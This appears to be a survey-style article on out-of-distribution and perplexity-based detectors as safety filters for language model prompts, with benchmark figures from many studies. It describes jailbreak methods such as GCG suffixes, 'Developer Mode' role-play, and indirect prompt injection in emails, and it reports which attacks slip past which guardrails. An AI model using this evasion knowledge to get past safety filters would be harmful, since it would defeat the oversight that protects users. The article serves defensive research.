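# Anomaly and out-of-distribution detection for text as a safety filter on language model inputs

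## What counts as unusual text, and how is a detector scored?

Anomaly detection means finding items that differ markedly from most of a collection. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is closely related and means judging whether a new item came from the same source as a given collection, called the reference set. Engineers use these methods to monitor network traffic and inspect factory parts. For a large language model, the item is a piece of text, usually a user's prompt, and the detector is one part of a safety filter, the software that screens text entering or leaving the model.

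The main component of such a filter is usually a guard model, a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. An OOD detector doesn't need these labels. It scores each text by how much the text differs from the reference set, and the filter flags any text whose score passes a threshold. One reason to add an OOD detector is that a guard model can misclassify text unlike its training examples.

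### Unusual, harmful, adversarial

Researchers use the terms for detecting unusual inputs loosely. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) identified five overlapping research problems that had developed separately: anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. They argue that anomaly detection requires a clear definition of "normal". For example, building a detector for things that are not hot dogs requires first defining a hot dog.

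If the reference set is the reviews on a film site, a review written as a sonnet is an anomaly but still in-distribution, because it came from the same site. A two-line toaster review from a shopping site is out-of-distribution (OOD), though it may look ordinary among the film reviews. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, where an anomaly can lie in a sparse region of the original distribution without any change of source. Many authors nonetheless use "anomaly" and "OOD" interchangeably.

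Neither property amounts to harm. "How do I build a pipe bomb?" is short, grammatical English of a kind that a guard model's training set is likely to contain. A Swahili request for a pilau recipe is harmless but would be foreign to an English-only safety dataset. Some researchers deliberately treat unfamiliar text as potentially harmful. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses about 40,000 safe prompts from three public instruction datasets as its reference set and treats any significant departure from it as a potential threat. Their formal definition of the "harmful" source includes off-topic queries along with toxic text and attacks. They justify this by arguing that adversarial prompts must depart from typical language to work. That is plausible for some attacks, but a plainly worded malicious request needs no odd phrasing, so the extent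 to which unfamiliar and harmful text overlap has to be tested by experiment.

An adversarial input is one crafted to make a model fail. The main case here is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer that developers trained the model to refuse. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, separate this problem from OOD detection because, they argue, an attack exploits the built-in tendencies of a family of models, whereas the source of an input doesn't depend on which model reads it. The same prompt can therefore jailbreak one model and fail on another, even though its distance from the reference set stays the same. Yang and colleagues instead count adversarial examples among the shifts in the input distribution. Both views have some merit for text, because gibberish appended to a request looks strange by almost any standard,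 while a fluent story wrapped around the same request may not.

### One score for the whole text

Sentence-level detection gives a single score to a whole sentence, prompt or conversation. A token-level detector scores each token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model reads as a unit, so it can locate the unusual span. A statistical test on a whole corpus can show that this month's prompts differ from last month's, but it doesn't identify which prompts to block. Ganguly and colleagues call the per-text problem harder because the classical tests compare two whole samples, while a filter has to judge each text.

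A detector can combine token scores into a sentence-level score, but averaging them can hide a few anomalous tokens. Suppose 195 of a prompt's 200 tokens score 3 and the other five score 12. The average is 3.2, close to that of an ordinary prompt, although the maximum is four times the usual token score. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, which introduces the benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They averaged a score based on perplexity over entire conversations. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. The signal was weak where only a few tokens were anomalous, as when an assistant lied about a failed function call.

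Labels go through a similar conversion. *AD-NLP* (Bejan, Manolache and Popescu, 2023), a benchmark for text anomalies, uses a corpus in which linguists had marked individual words as metaphors, and relabels each sentence as containing a metaphor or not. One marked word therefore makes a whole sentence anomalous, which puts a detector that averages over the sentence at a disadvantage.

### Unfamiliar compared with what?

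Text is "out of distribution" only relative to a specified reference set. Bejan and colleagues, for example, treat each class of a dataset in turn as normal and all the others as outliers, so a newsgroup post about religion is normal in one run and an anomaly in another.

For a filter on a language model, at least four sets of text could define what is usual. The first is pretraining text, the very large body of writing from which the model first learned to predict words. The second is post-training data, the much smaller sets of instructions, answers and refusals that developers use afterwards to shape the model's behaviour. The other two are the guard model's own training data and the service's normal user traffic. The table compares two prompts against all four, assuming that the guard model's developers used only English examples and that the service is a cookery assistant for Kenyan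 households.

| Reference set | A pilau recipe request in Swahili | An English role-play jailbreak, long in circulation on forums |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Familiar | Familiar |
| Post-training data | Familiar if the developers included Swahili | Familiar if the developers trained refusals on it |
| Guard model's training data | Unfamiliar | Familiar, as an example labelled unsafe |
| Normal user traffic | Familiar | Unfamiliar |

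The bottom two rows give opposite answers for both prompts. A high score relative to the guard model's training data suggests that the classifier may be unreliable on that prompt, while a high score relative to normal traffic means only that customers seldom write this way. The jailbreak column shows another problem. A guard model's training data include unsafe examples, so a prompt's similarity to the full set doesn't indicate that it is safe. Feng and colleagues avoid this by fitting their perplexity and distance detectors only to the safe conversations.

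Feng and colleagues' choice of reference set also determines what their results mean. Commercial guard models have already seen vast safety datasets, so it is hard for an outsider to find a failure that is certainly new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 labelled conversations, deliberately leaving out certain kinds of failure, and then tested the models on those kinds. They concede that not all of the test sets are out of distribution with respect to pretraining text, but argue that this matters little because a model learns which behaviour is acceptable mostly in post-training. That assumption is reasonable, and their guard models did often miss the held-out failures, but "out of distribution" in their paper always means outside a training set they built themselves.

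### Kinds and degrees of difference

A text can differ from a reference set in what it means or in how it is written. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, made this distinction precise for text classifiers by splitting a text's features into semantic features, which correlate with the label the classifier predicts, and background features, which are independent of it. A semantic shift occurs when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, a category it has never handled. If a classifier of film reviews is given book reviews, the shift is in the background features, because the reviews use much the same words of praise, with "book" in place of "movie".

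Under this definition, a change of topic can count as a background shift, as in the books example, because the label there is sentiment rather than topic. For a guard model the label is harm, so a new category of dangerous request would be a semantic shift, while a known category rewritten in slang or as a legal contract would be a background shift.

The two kinds of unusual text call for different detectors. AUROC is one measure of how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the group to be flagged scores higher than a randomly chosen text from the other group, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Arora and colleagues tested short film reviews against Yelp business reviews, perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.987, while a score based on the classifier's confidence reached 0.575. When they held out news topics instead, perplexity fell to 0.602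 and classifier confidence reached 0.789.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) text also varies in degree. Near OOD text resembles the reference set and far OOD text does not, although no agreed measure separates the two. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) sorted datasets by human intuition. With HuffPost headlines on seven subjects as the reference set, they counted headlines on other subjects as near, reviews of films and businesses as far, and text in languages other than English as "distinct". Their best detector, which measures distance to the nearest training texts, scored 0.801 on the other headlines, between 0.964 and 0.998 on the reviews, and 0.996 on the foreign languages. They also scrambled words from the reference headlines into nonsense of the same length. The same detector scored only 0.676 on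 this text, though a human reader would call it bizarre. Whether text is near or far therefore depends on what a score is sensitive to.

### From score to flag

Nearly every method in this literature follows the same procedure. The developer collects a reference set of texts, chooses a scoring rule, sets a threshold and flags any text whose score falls beyond it. The score might measure how improbable the wording is, or the distance between embeddings, which are vectors that a model computes to represent texts. Feng and colleagues flag high scores, while Arora and colleagues define their score so that low values are suspect.

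A detector's score is only a proxy for where a text came from, since a text such as "Good morning" can come from any source. Li and colleagues make a related objection to detectors built on ordinary classifiers. These detectors measure whether an input produces atypical internal features or an uncertain prediction, and neither is the same as coming from another distribution. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard distance score separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the chance level of 0.5, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. The same argument applies to any text classifier with a narrow set of labels.

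Setting the threshold also requires data. Feng and colleagues set theirs so that 1% of held-out safe conversations from the reference source score above it, which requires no examples of the failures they hope to catch. Shafaei and colleagues warn against tuning on outliers from one dataset and then testing on more outliers from that same dataset. In their image experiments, methods that scored well this way did much worse when the test outliers came from a third dataset.

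### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Positives are the texts that the filter should flag, and negatives are the rest. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of positives that the filter flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, and lowering it never reduces either rate. FPR@95 is the FPR at the threshold where recall is 95%. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to performance at any particular threshold.

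A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still miss half of the positive texts when its false positive rate is held at 1%. Suppose the scores of negative texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of positive texts follow one with mean *d* and the same standard deviation. The AUROC is then Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, so an AUROC of 0.95 requires *d* ≈ 2.33. A 1% false positive rate also requires a threshold of about 2.33. This is the mean of the positive scores, so half of the positives score below the threshold.

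| False positive rate | Threshold | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.68 | 95% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 85% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 22% |

So a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only about 50% of its targets at a 1% false positive rate and about 22% at 0.1%. Another detector with the same AUROC can have different rates. If the positive curve is twice as wide and shifted to keep AUROC at 0.95, recall at 1% FPR rises to 75%, but FPR@95 worsens from 25% to 35%. If a paper reports only AUROC, readers can't tell which of these detectors it describes.

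Authors also disagree about which class is positive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD examples as positive, and Ganguly and colleagues do the same with harmful prompts, so their false positives are ordinary inputs that raise an alarm. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat in-distribution images as positive. Their "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images. A safety engineer would call this the miss rate. Yang and colleagues say that anomaly detection benchmarks also treat normal items as positive.

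Swapping which class counts as positive leaves AUROC unchanged if the sign of the score is also flipped, but it generally changes FPR@95. The detector with the wider curve above has an FPR@95 of 35% when the texts to be flagged are positive and 15% when the other texts are. From here on, "positive" always means the texts that a filter should flag.

### Early history

Statisticians were writing about "discordant observations" in the nineteenth century, but deep-learning work on the subject dates from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Their method treats an input as probably unfamiliar if the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability a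 classifier gives to any label, is low. With a film-review classifier, it detected product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. With a newsgroup classifier, it detected five subjects missing from the training data with an AUROC of 0.75. Two years later Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich added outlier exposure. They fine-tuned the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over the labels for sentences from Wikipedia, hoping that it would also do so for other kinds of outliers. It did in their tests, where AUROC for a film-review classifier rose from 0.616 to 0.893. Arora and colleagues later objected to pairing arbitrary datasets in such tests, since people who use a deployed system generally know what it is for and seldom send it inputs meant for a different task.

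## Why might a safety filter need to notice unfamiliar inputs?

Someone trying to misuse a chatbot has good reason to send text unlike what its safety filter was trained on. The argument for adding an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to the filter starts from that incentive and rests on four premises.

1. Guard models make more errors on text unlike their training data. To support this, researchers have to compare error rates on familiar and unfamiliar text of similar difficulty.
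2. New attacks and unforeseen situations produce such text. The evidence needed is dated traffic, with a classifier built on the early part and tested on the later part.
3. A detector can notice the difference without examples of the new attack. A fair test keeps the attack out of everything the developer uses to build the detector, including the choice of threshold.
4. Harmless unusual texts are few enough, or cheap enough to handle, for the flags to be useful. Settling this takes counts from real traffic and the cost of dealing with each flag.

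Even if all four are true, adding a detector may not improve the filter. Suppose a guard model misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and a detector flags 600 of the same 1,000. If the guard model already catches all 600, the detector adds nothing, because it helps only when it flags attacks that the guard model misses.

### Guard models on text they haven't seen

Researchers often test prompt classifiers on prompts from the same datasets that supplied the training examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates the scores. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious, and trained a simple classifier on the internal activations that a language model computes while reading a prompt. With activations from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996 on new prompts from the same datasets. AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left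 out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Many of these datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. This shortcut is therefore a plausible cause of the drop, but Fomin does not claim that it is the cause, because removing the 14 most suspicious features barely changed the result.

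The classifier also made more errors on harmless text when that text was unfamiliar. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the Enron archive when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when the data included none, although the two figures come from different samples. Its "unsafe" verdicts can therefore be as open to error on unfamiliar text as its "safe" ones. A filter that blocks whatever looks unfamiliar will keep these wrongly flagged emails blocked and block more harmless ones.

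Commercial guard models also show large drops in accuracy on new prompts, though the cause is harder to isolate. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guard models on public benchmarks and on 145 prompts created for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The smallest drop, for one of IBM's models, was 6.5 points. Young suspects that some developers had trained on the public prompts. But 75 of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as research or corporate work, so the new set may also have been harder. Feng and colleagues did control their guard model's training data, and its recall was 90.8% on familiar failures but averaged only about 31% on the seven kinds they had withheld.

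Unfamiliar attacks don't always defeat a classifier. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that classifies prompt embeddings, which its developers tested on attacks outside its training data. It caught all 60 prompts containing noise in the style of GCG, an attack that searches for characters that make a model comply when added to a request. It also caught all 100 harmful prompts written in Base64, which encodes text as a jumble of letters and digits. However, the filter decoded the Base64 before classifying it, and the developers credit the embeddings with preserving the meaning of the noisy requests, so in both cases the classifier received something close to a familiar kind of harmful request. After testing a third attack, the developers concluded that a single threshold may not suit every family of attacks.

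### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) puts prompts in date order, whereas leaving out a dataset only imitates the arrival of new text. Its benchmark contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real, timestamped chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, which gathers prompts from forums such as Reddit and Discord. Piet and colleagues relabelled this collection and discarded about two-thirds of its 2,674 distinct entries, many of them role-play stories that wouldn't work with a different harmful request.

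They simulated the remaining 3,000 jailbreaks using voting records from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and rated jailbreaks. Archived copies of the site had vote counts for 76 jailbreaks. One popular example told ChatGPT to act as if it were in a "Developer Mode". They drew ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, they favoured those with the most votes half the time, as a novice might, and those gaining votes fastest the other half, as an experienced user might. They attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak so that a classifier couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

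This procedure probably makes the changes look more gradual than they were. It draws 3,000 times from 76 jailbreaks, so each jailbreak appears about 40 times on average. A jailbreak also enters the data only on the day its vote count peaked, so the benchmark leaves out the earlier period when the jailbreak was least familiar and few people were using it.

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on labelled prompts from the first month and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. This is good evidence that attacks change and that a fixed classifier gets worse as they do, although nobody measured how far each missed prompt lay from the first month's text. The researchers studied only single-message attacks that were written by people and reusable with any request, and they assumed that attackers weren't trying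 to evade the detector.

Retraining almost eliminated the decline. Each week, Piet and colleagues retrained the classifier on all the prompts so far, labeled either by humans or by the previous week's classifier. The table gives recall over the whole test period.

| Classifier | Recall at 1% false positive rate | Recall at 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
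| Retrained weekly with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, the fixed classifier missed 42 jailbreaks in every thousand and the retrained ones missed three. Retraining on the classifier's own labels works when attacks change slowly, because the classifier still recognises most new variants and can learn from them before the next change. But it needs enough labelled data at the start. When Piet and colleagues labelled only the first week of data, recall with self-labelling was 97.5% at a 1% false positive rate, slightly worse than never retraining. Sudden changes are a bigger problem, because a classifier that labels a new attack as harmless will then train on that wrong label.

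A separate system, called active monitoring, is meant for sudden changes. It tests what a prompt does to a model. If the model's answer is harmful, a language model separates the harmful request from the surrounding text. Suppose the prompt was a "Developer Mode" script ending in a question about breaking into a neighbour's shed. The system replaces the shed question with ten other harmful requests in turn, each about a different kind of harm, and submits the resulting prompts to a small language model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the script as a jailbreak. It counts kinds of harm because a model may ignore the replacements and keep answering the original question, in which case all ten answers concern the same harm.

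At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts. The retrained classifier did better on these familiar styles of attack but worse on two automated attacks absent from the benchmark, GCG and AutoDAN (which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm). Among the prompts that drew harmful answers, active monitoring caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks, while the retrained classifier caught 14% and 10%. So weekly retraining kept up with gradual change, but the classifier still missed most attacks made in a different way. Active monitoring isn't an OOD detector, however. It has no reference set and can't screen a prompt before the model answers.

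### Guardrails across nine attacks

A wider comparison found equally sharp differences between attacks. In *SoK*, a systematic study of guardrails against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 guardrail configurations against nine attacks. Guardrails include guard models and other filters placed around a language model. The table shows the share of attacks that got past each of three guardrails. Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta. WildGuard and GuardReasoner are larger guard models, and the table uses the versions that read only the user's input. GuardReasoner reasons before giving a verdict.

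| Attack | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from the internet | 0% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| LLM-Fuzzer: altered versions of human-written templates | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| GCG | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 42% | 2% | 1% |
| TAP: prompts that another model writes and refines | 94% | 6% | 7% |
| DrAttack: a request split into fragments | 94% | 50% | 36% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali | 100% | 79.7% | 34.9% |
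| ActorAttack: a request spread over several messages | 99.5% | 75.7% | 74% |
| X-Teaming: a conversation that adapts to the replies | 100% | 98% | 96% |

Prompt Guard stopped every human-written jailbreak and every altered template, but let through nearly everything in the last five rows of the table. This suggests that it recognises one style of attack. But Wang and colleagues don't establish which attacks each guardrail met in training, so we can't tell from the table whether attacks got through because they were unfamiliar or because they were hard to detect. A request spread over several messages, for example, would be hard to catch even for a guard model trained on many examples.

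An attack that passes a guardrail may still fail. All the Bengali requests passed Prompt Guard, but only 4.4% obtained a fully harmful answer from Llama-3-8B, the same share as with no guardrail. Wang and colleagues also tested guardrails built on language models against 203 prompt injections, which are texts with embedded instructions for a model to follow. The guardrails kept working as safety checks but were modest at best at catching the injections.

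### Noticing the difference without examples

An OOD detector can be built before anyone has seen a new attack. Ganguly and colleagues, for instance, fitted theirs only to safe prompts. Whether such a detector detects a particular attack depends on what its score measures.

The guardrail study included one filter of this sort, which flagged any prompt with a perplexity above a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests in a public benchmark. The filter caught 38% of the GCG attacks and none of the other eight kinds, including the requests in Bengali. A lower threshold would have flagged more attacks but also more ordinary prompts. Still, the result shows that a detector that needs no examples of attacks can miss most kinds of them.

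Many detectors measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. Li and colleagues point out that the best way to measure this distance depends on the unfamiliar data, so a developer who has only the training data must guess which measure to use. A measure that separates Swahili from English may not separate a fraudulent invoice from a genuine one. The claim that a detector needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs is safest when the kind of difference is specified, and a developer needs some idea of which kinds to expect.

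### Unusual prompts and harmful prompts

The table below sorts four invented prompts by harm and by familiarity. The reference set for familiarity is a guard model's training data, which is mostly everyday English.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | "How long should I boil an egg?" | "Write a text message that tricks my grandmother into sending me her bank PIN." |
| Unusual | A question in Faroese about when to plant potatoes | The same PIN request disguised as assembly instructions for a wardrobe, with every word spelled backwards |

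A guard model is meant to separate the harmful column from the harmless one, and it should be most reliable in the top row, where it has had the most training. An OOD detector separates the bottom row from the top. If the filter flags a prompt whenever either component does, the detector can help catch more disguised requests like the wardrobe example, but it will also flag the question about potatoes. Feng and colleagues saw such false alarms when a distance-based detector flagged almost all of their harmless Swahili conversations, until they added a few such conversations to its reference set.

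If the guard model misses the plainly worded request for a PIN, even a detector that measures familiarity perfectly will miss it, because its wording is familiar. Young's harmful prompts framed as research or business may also count as familiar, since professional English is common in most text collections. Guard models also make mistakes on harmless prompts in familiar language. In the guardrail study, one guardrail flagged 22.1% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they sound toxic.

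Wrongly flagging the Faroese question matters more if the system then blocks it, which turns away a gardener, than if it sends the question to a slower, more careful classifier, which takes some extra time and computing. The number of harmless but unfamiliar prompts matters too, because on a service with few attackers even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than detected attacks.

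### The case for broader training data

A critic can accept that guard models fail on unfamiliar text and still think an OOD detector is the wrong remedy, because rarity is a poor proxy for harm. People write odd prompts because they speak a less common language, have an unusual job or are playing with words, and even a perfect measure of oddness would flag them along with attackers. Attackers can also adapt by writing plainly. Labelled examples train a classifier to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is the filter's purpose, and they can also improve it on ordinary prompts. On this view, a developer with a limited budget would do better to collect labelled examples that cover more languages, more styles of attack and more harmless but unusual prompts.

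Several results above support this position. Piet and colleagues raised recall from 95.8% to 99.7% by retraining, with no OOD detector and no human labels after the first month. In Wang and colleagues' study, nearly all the TAP attacks passed Prompt Guard, but the better guard models stopped over 90% of them. Fomin also tried a method based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the mean of a reference set after allowing for how much the set varies in each direction. On datasets left out of training, this method was 5.8 points less accurate than the trained classifier.

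But a developer can't collect examples of an attack that nobody has thought of, and training on many datasets doesn't guarantee that a classifier will generalise. Fomin trained a classifier on 16 datasets at a time and tested it on another that had been left out. It caught 90.8% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Feng and colleagues likewise found that adding other kinds of failure to the training data helped with only some of the kinds they had withheld. The evidence favours retraining for gradual change. The argument for a detector is stronger for abrupt change, where the retrained classifier in Piet and colleagues' study caught few of the automated attacks.

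A developer could also use a detector to choose which prompts people should label, so that unfamiliar text enters the training data sooner. The quality of the labels would matter. Piet and colleagues retrained their classifier each week on only the half of the prompts it was least sure about, using the classifier's own labels, which were presumably least reliable for those prompts. Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below that of the classifier they never retrained.

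## Can improbable wording reveal an adversarial input?

Some jailbreaks, such as those made with GCG, attach a string of gibberish to a readable request. Because a language model is trained to predict text, it can measure how improbable that string is, usually as perplexity. Researchers tried perplexity filters early as a defence. These filters catch most gibberish but almost no fluent attacks.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

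A language model reads a text in order and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that did come next gives the probability of the whole text, or its likelihood. For a text *x* of *n* tokens,

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This product shrinks with every token, which makes it awkward for comparing texts of different lengths. Researchers therefore take the negative natural logarithm of each token's probability, in units called nats, and average over the tokens. A token with a probability of 5% scores about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 8,100 scores about 9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average:

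PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 is what a model would score if it had to guess each token from 20 equally likely candidates.

Take a prompt of 200 tokens, in which 180 ordinary tokens score 3 nats each and a run of 20 strange ones scores 9 each. The total is 720 nats and the average is 3.6, so the perplexity is about 37. Without the strange tokens it would be about 20. That difference is easy to miss, since a harmless prompt on an unusual subject could also average 3.6 nats. Yet the strange run on its own has a perplexity of about 8,100. The more ordinary text surrounds it, the less it affects the score for the whole prompt:

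| Ordinary tokens around the 20 strange ones | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| 20 | 403 |
| 80 | 67 |
| 180 | 37 |
| 980 | 23 |

A windowed filter avoids this dilution by splitting the prompt into short chunks and flagging it if the perplexity of any chunk exceeds the threshold. With chunks of 10 tokens, a strange run of 20 always fills at least one chunk, so the highest score is 8,100 however long the prompt is. With chunks of 20, a boundary could split the run in half and leave two half-strange chunks, each with a perplexity of about 403.

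Short windows are noisier, however. Suppose the scores of ordinary tokens vary independently around 3 nats with a standard deviation of 3. The average then has a standard deviation of about 0.2 nats over 200 tokens and about 0.95 nats over 10. The filter also scores the prompt by the highest-perplexity chunk of 20, which in an ordinary prompt would typically have a perplexity near 120 (treating the averages as normally distributed). A windowed filter therefore needs a much higher threshold than a whole-prompt filter, and a chemical formula or a Welsh place name may still exceed it.

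The smallest possible window is one token. A single rare word is weak evidence of an attack, so a detector that judges individual tokens needs more than each token's own score. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes a detector that also uses the token's context.

### Gibberish suffixes

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of filter against GCG on five open chat models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. This threshold let all of those requests through, so the filter could flag only what the attack had added.

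At most 1% of the attack prompts passed the whole-prompt filter on any of the models, and none passed the version with 10-token windows. The whole-prompt filter probably did so well because the requests were short. For example, "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" has fewer tokens than the 20-token suffix, so little ordinary text diluted the score. A suffix at the end of a long document would be a harder test.

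Jain and colleagues also ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. Averaged over the five models, 93.7% passed the whole-prompt filter and 91.1% passed the windowed one. The rates depended on which model computed the perplexity. The windowed filter passed 97.5% of the instructions with one model and 83.9% with another. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting about one harmless prompt in ten untenable. They suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences, such as having a second model paraphrase the request, or using the flags to help identify malicious users. The windowed filter had more false alarms but worked better against attackers who knew about it.

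The guardrail study by Wang and colleagues set its threshold by the same rule, but its filter caught only 38% of GCG attacks. Different scoring models or suffixes could explain the gap. The rule is also fragile, because one oddly worded request in the collection raises the threshold for every prompt.

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) examined false alarms on a much larger scale. It used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 machine-made attack prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially single words and short phrases containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

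Since the attack prompts were long and the improbable ordinary prompts were mostly short, Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. It achieved an F2 score of 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for the best threshold on perplexity alone. The F2 score combines recall with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and gives more weight to recall. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 genuine suffix attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

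This improvement required training the classifier on labelled attacks. The classifier learned that this particular attack produces long prompts, which makes it closer to a guard model with two inputs than to an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. An attack with a different typical length could defeat it.

Strange-looking text can also have very low perplexity, because perplexity measures how predictable a text is. Some of Alon and Kamfonas's prompts still ended in the attack program's harmless starting text, a row of 20 exclamation marks, and had perplexities below 18. The row looks odd to a person, but a language model can easily predict each mark after the first few.

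### Readable attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind test of a perplexity filter against a different threat, indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants an instruction in material a model will retrieve, such as an email. The filter scored the retrieved email. The researchers set the threshold by targeting a false positive rate of about 1% on harmless emails, rather than by using harmful requests.

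At that setting, the filter caught 75% of the unreadable attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the attacks from two methods that produce readable text. A model used to judge whether the text contained an injection caught 65% and 88% of the two readable kinds on Flash, and 100% and 99% on Pro, while flagging no more than 2% of harmless emails.

In a separate comparison of window sizes, windows of 20 tokens worked best, catching 90.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Jain and colleagues had found 10 tokens best on average for their attacks, so one window length may not suit every attack. Shi and colleagues note that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause many false positives. Their 1% false positive rate applies to emails, and a programming assistant using the same threshold could have a much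 higher rate.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) found the same split between gibberish and fluent attacks in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, where they tested a whole-prompt perplexity filter as a baseline for their own method. On the open model Vicuna-13B, the filter cut the success rate of GCG from 80% to 3%. Two attacks that produce readable prompts, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded 69% and 75% of the time with or without the filter. The success rate of another attack that tampers with a suffix fell only from 89% to 88%, possibly because a longer prompt diluted the suffix's effect on perplexity.

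*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that screen a model's input, tested a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of fluent attacks at five thresholds. The detector flagged none of the records at any threshold, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks. The audit attributes the failure to deploying the detector against attacks it was never meant to catch, rather than to its design, because its inventors had acknowledged that it fails on human-written prompts.

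Lowering the threshold further is unlikely to help. Fluent attacks can have the same or lower perplexity than harmless prompts, because polished prose is often easier to predict than a hurried question with typos.

Even at ordinary settings, the filter's effect on harmless users varies widely. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) found that a perplexity filter correctly classified 88% of harmless writing, reasoning and general-knowledge prompts, compared with 98% for the guard model LlamaGuard. Lin and colleagues instead measured the effect on answers. With the filter in place, the share of instructions followed correctly fell from 47.0% to 46.4% for Vicuna-13B and from 61.6% to 58.1% for a model from Alibaba. Neither model's AlpacaEval score changed.

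### When likelihood points the wrong way

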